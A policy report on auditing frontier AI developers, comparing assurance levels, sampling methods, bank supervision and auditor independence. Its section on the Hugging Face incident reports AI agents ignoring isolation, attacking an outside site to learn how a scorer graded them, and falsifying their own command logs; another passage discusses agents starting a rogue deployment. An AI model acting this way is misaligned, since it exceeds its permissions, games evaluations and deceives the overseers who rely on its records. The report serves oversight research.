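| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on or off | Written statements, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
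| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Gray-box access, samples of training and testing logs | Unredacted safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, training data | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box access, tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

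At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor should notice obvious gaps between the company's policy and its documents, but would not learn about a model the company never mentioned.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the tested model is the one in use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. These checks can expose careless work or a habit of reporting only favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying, so a sustained effort to hide something could succeed.

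At AAL-3, the auditor can examine anything and monitors the company continuously. This should reveal most concealment, including large secret training runs, if the company keeps adequate records of its computing. A company could still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring system.

AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. The researchers think it might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. The auditor would use logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace, and special hardware to confirm which computations the chips had carried out. Even then, the auditor could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

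The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 possible immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of the time, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

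The main technical obstacle is showing that nothing important is missing from the evidence an auditor sees. Someone could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safeguard with a small software change, without necessarily leaving an obvious record. Audits at the recommended levels are therefore good at finding mistakes but poor at detecting fraud. They are a sensible place to start, although a developer's motive to deceive an auditor is strongest when it has the most to hide.

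American laws and bills don't use this scale. An Illinois auditor who received only documents would not reach even AAL-1, which includes interviews and tests of the model. The FRONTIER Act would guarantee access to staff and systems, so its compliance audit could reach AAL-2 if the auditor had enough time and money.

### Checking one promise

A developer's framework might say that "every model is tested before internal deployment". OpenAI makes a similar promise in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), which says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

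If a developer promises to test every model before internal deployment, the auditor first has to establish what that promise means. "Every model" could mean each major model or every version that staff save and adjust during training. "Internal deployment" could begin when ten engineers get access or when the whole company does. A developer that chose the narrower meaning each time could keep its promise while some employees used untested versions for weeks.

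Once the definitions are clear, the auditor needs several kinds of record:

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| List of model versions | Which versions the promise covers |
| Access logs | When an employee or internal program first used each version |
| Test results, with a digital fingerprint of the version | When the tests finished, and whether staff tested the version they later deployed |
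| Approvals and exceptions | Who allowed the deployment, and whether anyone waived the rule |
| Computing records | Whether staff ran a version that isn't on the list |

If the tests finished on Thursday but the access logs show that programmers had already used the model on Monday, the company broke its promise. It also broke the promise if the dates are in order but the tested model's fingerprint belongs to an earlier version, because nobody tested the version that employees received.

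A large developer could have too many internal deployments for the auditor to check them all. If a share r of the deployments broke the rule and the auditor picks n of them at random, the chance of missing every breach is approximately:

(1 − r)^n

If 2 percent of cases broke the rule, an auditor who samples 50 has about a 36 percent chance of finding no breaches (0.98^50). With a sample of 150, the chance falls to about 5 percent (0.98^150).

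An auditor can use the same formula to estimate how many breaches a clean sample could have missed. If none of 50 sampled deployments broke the rule, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 6 percent of all deployments did. At a company with 1,000 deployments, that could still mean nearly 60 breaches. With a clean sample of 150, the limit falls to about 2 percent, or 20 breaches.

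If an auditor found one breach in a sample of 50, the best estimate of the breach rate would be 2 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.05 percent to 11 percent. The auditor would learn more by finding out why the breach happened. One employee may have misread a date, or a whole department may routinely skip the tests when rushed.

Random sampling also gives every deployment the same chance of being checked, regardless of its risk. A random sample of 50 deployments out of 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of including the most dangerous one, so the auditor should check every deployment of the most capable models and sample the rest. The auditor also has to compare the company's list of deployments with the computing records, because no sample can include a deployment that is missing from the list. Even if every model was tested on time, the tests might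 be too easy, which an adequacy assessment would need to examine.

### What reviewers have found from outside and inside

A compliance audit might find lapses like Anthropic's in 2024, which the company reported itself. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says it completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

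The weak tests were more serious than the three-day delay because they could have made a model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the lapses, but readers have to trust its judgement of how much the lapses mattered and its claim that it found only a few.

Some outside groups have compared companies by reading what they publish. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a review by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, which scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and found even the best of them weak. Google DeepMind objected that the review didn't take all of its safety work into account. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ in its safety index and found that four leading developers had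 weakened earlier commitments. Comparing published frameworks helps in judging companies' promises but can't establish whether employees keep them.

The evaluation group METR has done more of its work with inside access. METR's *Featured Research* lists reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models, published in October 2025 and March 2026, and of its report on risks from automated research, published in May 2026. In these reviews, METR examined the company's reasoning about a risk, which differs from checking whether staff followed a safety framework. The researchers who proposed the assurance levels count the first review among the earliest AAL-1 audits.

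METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public information about how employees used them. According to its summary of the report, METR also surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about their use of AI tools.

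The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR did not claim to have found such a deployment. Nobody could have reached this conclusion by testing only the companies' public products, because it depended on how employees used the agents and how closely the companies watched them.

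### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside investigation so far followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

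To check how complete the new set was, the researchers then picked 100 random messages from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they could see slightly more than 90 percent of that activity.

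With this evidence, they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

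In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the evidence by making the record show a different command from the one it ran. Every case the researchers found was a small experiment, and the agents apparently aimed to fool the scorer, not human investigators. But auditors normally treat such logs as reliable. A developer that wants its agents' logs to count as evidence will need to keep copies that the agents can't access.

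The researchers could not put questions to the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. They had to request data and rely on OpenAI to supply it. The terms also limited what they could investigate and let OpenAI redact non-public information:

| Within the agreed scope | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what instructions they had | How well OpenAI's safeguards worked |
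| What the agents did and how they reasoned | How the behaviour arose in training |
| Whether they collaborated or hid their actions | Whether it was part of a wider pattern |
| Whether the design of the test contributed | How far the security breach extended |
| Events from June 26 to July 13 | The later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| | Whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate |

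The investigation is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but weak evidence of how well OpenAI managed the risk. A compliance auditor would also have asked whether staff had put the required safeguards in place and who had approved the test. OpenAI says it also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

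A company can also get its management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard requires an "AI management system", meaning policies and procedures for handling AI risks. The company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An outside certification body examines the system and issues a certificate if it meets the standard.

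An ISO 42001 certifier checking the promise to test every model would look for a written procedure, someone responsible for it, and evidence that staff use it. That overlaps with a compliance audit. But the standard applies to organisations of every kind and doesn't define how much help with a biological weapon would make a model too dangerous to deploy.

A company can also certify the management system for only some of its products and leave out its research models, so it matters what the certificate covers. The certificate is useful mostly as a foundation for an audit, because a company that already keeps good records of its tests and approvals will be much easier to audit. The auditor can then spend more time on questions that require expertise in frontier AI.

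### Whether auditors can keep up

AI companies can change quickly between annual audits, and even the standard they are audited against can change several times before the auditor reports. Anthropic's policy page lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February 24 and May 26, 2026, and a fifth, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Most of the changes after February were small, but an auditor would have to work out which version applied when each decision was made.

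The reviews also take time. Anthropic published its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, and METR's review followed on March 12. METR's study of the four companies covered a period that ended on March 16 but appeared on May 19, nine weeks later. A developer that deployed a new model internally every month would have introduced two more by then. An annual audit can still find a procedure that fails repeatedly, but to catch one dangerous deployment in time, auditors would have to do a review before each major deployment.

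Yearly audits of the largest developers wouldn't require an enormous number of people. Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes eight people six months, or four years of one person's work. The five or so companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would then need about 20 full-time auditors in total. Reviews of individual deployments would require more, and continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would require many more.

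Finding people with the right skills is harder. A full audit needs specialists in machine learning, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance, and few organisations employ all of them. The paper on assurance levels suggests that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialist firms for parts of it. It also suggests training academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills, and creating a system of accreditation. Fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply of auditors, since a small firm might turn down the riskiest developers if one disputed finding could bankrupt it.

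For now, developers often turn to the same few groups. METR worked with all four companies in its spring study and investigated the July attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. Reviewers who see several companies can compare the companies' methods, but they can't examine every company in depth at the same time.

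AI tools could let a small team read far more evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in free computing credits, to analyse transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They could not have covered so much material in six days without it. But the AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, often missed the most important findings, and made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. METR expects that some errors remain. An auditor who uses such tools should at least check a sample of the tools' output by hand and report how often it was wrong.

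Even with more staff and better tools, auditors would have to rely on the same weak tests as government reviewers. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations are less reliable for a larger system than for a single model, and even less reliable for several agents working together, because more things can affect the result. Models may also behave differently when being tested.

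## What bank supervision shows about regulating by company

American officials have examined banks since the 19th century, so banking offers far more evidence than AI does on whether outsiders can check a whole company. Bank examiners also face the AI auditor's main difficulty, which is that the company they are checking holds most of the information they need.

### How supervisors oversee a bank

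The US Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely as they grow. Each company with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets has one official in charge of its supervision, who draws on a shared pool of examiners. Each company above $100 billion has a dedicated team. Between examinations, the team meets the bank's managers and reads its internal risk reports. It also joins reviews of the same subject at several banks, so that officials can compare them.

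A bank's duties also grow with its size. Large banks must meet stricter requirements for capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and easily sold assets that let a bank repay its depositors). They run stress tests to estimate whether they would survive events such as a recession or a wave of withdrawals, and examiners judge whether those tests are good enough.

Examiners then give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. The rating affects how much the bank pays for deposit insurance, whether the Federal Reserve will lend to it, and whether it may open branches or merge (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, *Inconsistent Regulators*, 2013).

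If examiners find a problem, they can ask the bank to sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal commitment to fix it. Regulators can also remove a bank's senior managers, end its deposit insurance or order it to stop a practice, all without first winning a lawsuit. An auditor in Illinois will see many of the same kinds of records but can't order a developer to do anything.

### Why AI might resemble banking more than medicine

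Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banking depends partly on how quickly products change. Developing a drug takes years, and the process changes little from year to year, so officials can examine each drug separately. Financial products change quickly and vary from firm to firm, so American law imposes many duties on the firm as a whole and adjusts them to its size.

The comparison also depends on the claim that AI safety comes mostly from how a company operates day to day. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a frontier system, like a large bank, could spread disruption widely. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses relied on one system, a single successful attack could disrupt all of them.

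Both claims are plausible, and the Hugging Face attack supports the second, since it happened during a test inside OpenAI. They give a regulator reason to look at the whole company, but the regulator may still miss what matters or fail to act on it. Bank supervisors have a mixed record on both.

### When banks calculate their own risk

The closest parallel in banking to auditing a developer against its own framework is a rule that lets banks calculate their own risk. Under the Basel rules, an international agreement that national governments put into effect, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results, and must hold capital equal to a set share of the total. If the share is 8 percent, a €100 million loan requires €8 million in capital at a risk weight of 100 percent and €4 million at a weight of 50 percent.

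The first Basel agreement, in 1988, used a few fixed weights to set how much capital a bank needed for each loan. A loan to a shaky company needed as much capital as a loan to a sound one, so banks had a reason to lend to the shaky company, which they could charge more interest. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate reduced the loan's weight, so the bank needed less capital.

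The reform had strong safeguards. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before moving loans to the new system, and supervisors had to approve the model. The bank then had to validate it every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how well this worked in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted their own models, but those 45 held about half the loans. These banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two of them could be lending to the same firm in the same year under different rules. One bank's estimate of the firm's probability of default determined how much capital the loan required, while the other bank was still waiting for approval, so its estimate had no effect on capital. Both banks were estimating the same probability, so their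 estimates should have been about the same.

Banks' default estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected required capital. For a typical borrower, that reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with later defaults. If banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

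An honest failure to foresee a recession might explain part of the second result, but not the first, because both banks were assessing the same firm in the same economy. The under-reporting was also worst where banks had the most to gain from it, such as when they were short of capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they under-reported, which suggests they knew the risk was higher than their models' estimates.

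Behn and colleagues found that the errors were largest for loans made after the reform, so the models seem to have become less reliable once capital depended on them. Banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse them of fraud. An auditor who checked only whether staff had used the approved model correctly might have found nothing wrong.

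Plosser and Santos (2014) found a similar pattern in loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, they compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across a bank's portfolio, the difference in estimated default probability could reach one percentage point, enough to improve a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33 percent.

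These results are a serious warning about relying on AI developers' own risk assessments. The banks under-reported risk even though they were estimating something that happens often, other banks were estimating it too, and supervisors had approved their models. A developer assessing the chance of a catastrophe has more room for judgement, and may lose a whole product if it finds the risk too high.

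AI auditors could borrow the researchers' methods. Just as the interest rates revealed what banks believed about their borrowers, a developer's decisions may reveal what it believes about a model. If a company reports that a model poses little cybersecurity risk but lets only a few engineers use it, the auditor should ask why. Officials could also have two assessors examine the same model separately and compare their conclusions.

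### A floor under the banks' own figures

Basel III, the next version of the rules, still lets banks use their own models to calculate required capital, but the result can't fall below a floor based on the standard method that other banks use.

Imagine a bank that would need €800 million under the standard method, and a floor set at 70 percent of that amount, or €560 million:

| Capital according to the bank's own models | Capital it must hold |
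|---|---|
| €400 million | €560 million |
| €560 million | €560 million |
| €720 million | €720 million |

The floor limits the damage from under-reporting but doesn't remove the incentive to do it. A bank whose accurate figure was €720 million could still hold €160 million less by reporting €560 million. The floor would also force a bank whose loans were safe enough to require only €400 million to hold €160 million more than it needs.

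The equivalent for AI would be a set of precautions that every large developer had to take, whatever its own framework required. These might include a common test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons and a minimum level of security for model weights. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could serve this purpose if officials made them specific enough. A developer could still choose its own methods for everything else, as banks do.

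But a floor on precautions would not let AI regulators correct a developer's low estimate of risk. Bank regulators can check a bank's estimate for any loan against the number they get from the standard method. AI regulators have no such method for catastrophic risk.

### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit, many of them from technology companies, and it held securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it was selling some of those securities and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed it on March 10.

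Supervisors had already found many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, the oldest from June 2019, and supervisors had marked 12 of them as needing immediate attention. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its review of the collapse that the bank's managers and directors were at fault, but also that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". They moved slowly even after they had recognised serious problems:

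| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank's parent company passed $100 billion in assets and came under large-bank supervision |
| May to July 2021 | The previous supervisors finished their last ratings and found the company satisfactory |
| November 2021 | The new team issued six findings on liquidity, and considered rating governance "deficient" but decided it lacked enough support |
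| May 2022 | Examiners found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Supervisors rated governance "deficient" and planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issued a finding on interest rate risk, a weakness they had noticed in 2020 |
| March 2023 | The bank failed while the memorandum was still a draft |

The memorandum was only an informal measure, yet supervisors hadn't finished it after almost seven months. Several offices had to agree on the text, and officials waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, supervisors were too concerned with gathering more evidence and reaching consensus. The bank's earlier good ratings also made a bad rating harder to give.

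The size threshold made the delay worse. In 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which postponed stricter treatment of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. As the bank approached the new threshold, some supervisors held back because senior officials didn't want them to impose large-bank standards early. They began building the new team only after the bank had crossed the threshold.

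The same could happen with an AI developer that grows quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies to change more slowly than their models, but Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer's tier would be recalculated every month, which is often enough to catch such growth, but an assessor would still need months to learn how the company worked. One solution would be to begin a basic assessment when a developer reached, say, half the threshold for the next tier.

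Silicon Valley Bank failed its internal liquidity stress tests, and its managers changed some of the assumptions behind its risk measurements instead of fully dealing with the risks. An AI developer could similarly replace a test its model had failed with an easier one. An auditor should therefore look at the old tests as well as the current ones, and ask why the company changed them.

The Federal Reserve was investigating itself, but its admissions about its own staff are credible because they were embarrassing. Its criticism of earlier policy deserves a little more caution because Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, and the review partly blames decisions made before then. The review also acknowledges that tougher requirements might not have saved the bank.

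One bank failure can't show how well supervision usually works, since the public rarely hears about problems that examiners fix in time. But examiners were slow to act in other cases too. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 smaller banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the main risks without acting soon enough.

The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank is evidence against the idea that better audits would be enough. Examiners had good access and found real problems, and regulators had the power to order changes. Private AI auditors would have less power. Trahan's proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. That power would help only if officials were willing to use it against a successful company before anything had gone wrong.

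Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors felt they had to justify acting, but a law could require officials to justify delay instead by setting a deadline for each serious finding. For example, if a developer had not fixed an urgent security weakness within 60 days, it might have to stop using its newest model internally until it fixed the weakness or a senior official gave written reasons for an extension.

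### When two examiners rate the same bank

Examiners can also reach different conclusions from the same rules. Most state-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many of these banks, with examinations usually 12 or 18 months apart. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so if federal examiners consistently give lower ratings, that is unlikely to be because they visit when banks are doing badly.

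Agarwal and colleagues used this arrangement to study examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners were more likely to raise the ratings again. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgement. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, so the stricter examiners seem to have changed how banks behaved.

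Leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid from the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because those states could have differed in other ways. But a larger gap between an individual bank's state and federal ratings also predicted later trouble at that bank.

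Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about harming the local economy. State examiners also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no support for the theory that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

Both explanations could apply to AI. Several leading developers are based in California, where a state official might hesitate to take action that could reduce employment and tax revenue. Any agency could also lack the experts to challenge a developer's account of its own model. California, New York and Illinois have similar rules, but one state could enforce them much more strictly than another. An adequacy assessment would be especially prone to such differences because, like the rating of a bank's management, it depends heavily on judgement.

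If the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations (IVOs) took turns assessing each of the top developers, the Under Secretary could see whether one IVO consistently gave better results, which could help identify a lenient assessor. It would take a long time to be sure, because five developers with two reports each would produce only ten a year, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had 15 years of examinations of a large share of American banks. With so few reports, officials would learn more by asking a second IVO to repeat some assessments immediately. That would cost more and take up scarce experts' time, so it would make most sense for the riskiest models.

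### What banks have that AI developers lack

Bank supervisors can summarise much of what they care about in a capital ratio. A bank with $8 billion in capital can lose up to that amount, whether through bad loans, fraud or a computer failure, before its debts exceed its assets. Capital therefore gives some protection even when supervisors misjudge the cause of the losses. AI safety has no common unit like this. A developer can't make up for weak protection of its model weights by running more tests of whether its models give users help with pathogens. And no reserve of money could undo the release of a dangerous virus.

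Banks also have long records of losses. Behn and colleagues found a median default probability of 0.38 percent. Among 10,000 such borrowers, about 38 would default in a typical year. A bank that lowered its estimates by 26 percent would predict 28. If defaults were independent, a bank with correct estimates would have less than a 5 percent chance of seeing at least ten more defaults than it predicted, so a supervisor would have reason to be suspicious after one year. Real defaults tend to cluster in recessions, which makes the comparison harder, but supervisors can check the estimates again the next year.

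Similar records reveal under-reporting of risk in banks' trading. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, found that after a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported risk levels substantially more often in the following quarter. An AI supervisor cannot make a comparable count for a catastrophe that has never happened.

A supervisor could, however, record more common failures. Developers could report how often users got past a safeguard, how often staff deployed a model before its tests were complete, and how long each weakness took to fix. After a few years, officials could compare these numbers across companies and check them against developers' predictions. Officials would learn a good deal about how carefully a company was run, but much less about its chance of causing a catastrophe, because the worst failures may have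 different causes from the common ones.

Banks also need things that only the government can give them. A bank can't operate without a charter, would struggle to keep depositors without deposit insurance, and may need to borrow from the central bank in a crisis. Banks therefore have a strong reason to listen to their supervisors, even without a formal order. An AI developer doesn't currently need a charter, and most of its money comes from customers and investors. Jayapal's proposed federal charters would give the government similar leverage, but Illinois's audits would not.

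Closing a bank is also a better remedy than closing an AI developer would be. When California's regulator shut Silicon Valley Bank, it stopped the withdrawals. If a thief had already copied a model's weights, or the model was running outside its developer's control, shutting the company could remove the people best able to help. Supervisors of AI developers therefore have a stronger reason than bank supervisors to act early, even though they have less evidence.

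### New York's AI office

Broadband Breakfast reports that New York's RAISE Act creates an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

The office could use the department's rulemaking power to apply some of banking's lessons. It might require developers to report common failures in the same format, or to explain why they replaced one safety test with another. It could also learn from colleagues who have examined companies that know more about their own risks than any official does.

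The office will still lack some of a bank supervisor's advantages. The department can threaten to revoke a state bank's charter, but AI developers don't need a charter from New York, and the RAISE Act doesn't require yearly audits, which would give the office a regular outside view of each company. The office will also need people who understand frontier models, since experience examining banks doesn't teach officials to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. New York may have an advantage over California in that fewer of the leading developers are based in New York, so its officials may worry less about harming a local industry.

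## Whether auditors paid by the companies they audit stay independent

Under the Illinois act, an AI developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss an examiner who gives it a bad rating.

An auditor can favor a client without lying, by accepting a narrow reading of a promise, checking a smaller sample, or describing a serious failure as a suggestion for improvement. If companies prefer lenient auditors, those auditors will win more business even if none of them ever changes a report to please a client.

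### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors got work and were paid, then measured whether the auditors' reports became more accurate.

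From 1996, Gujarat required yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The rules were strict on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

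The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
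- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For particulates, a type of air pollution, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Honest measurement errors would not have clustered just below the limit, where auditors had put 73 percent of the plants and the engineers found only 19 percent.

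Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. Better incentives are therefore a more convincing explanation for the improvement than better auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The drop in pollution is less certain than the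 improvement in reporting, because a few very dirty plants affected the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Every plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each of them contributed. Accuracy pay for auditors started a year later, and reported pollution jumped at that point. This suggests that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other, because a central fund achieves little if a plant can still look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor whose work nobody checks can keep a higher fee without doing better work.

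The Gujarat results apply best to AI audits when a question has a right answer. Two competent auditors should agree on whether staff tested a model before deploying it, just as two engineers should agree on what a chimney emits. But two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, so repeating that assessment would be a weaker test of whether the first auditor was lenient. Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms to assign, while far fewer groups can audit a frontier developer.

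### Enron and the inspection of financial auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

Andersen collapsed the next year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites this as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which ought to make auditors careful. But Andersen had the same reason to be careful when it approved Enron's accounts. All of a firm's partners share the harm to its reputation, while the partner in charge of a huge client may personally have more to lose if that client leaves.

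Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, limited how long one partner can lead a company's audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require this. Companies still pay their own auditors, and the law relies heavily on inspectors to check the auditors' work afterwards.

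The board inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and a few at random. The most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

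| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **These four combined** | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

More than 20 years after Enron, a third of the inspected audits at two large firms lacked enough evidence. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025. The rates for all audits are probably lower, because inspectors look for risky audits.

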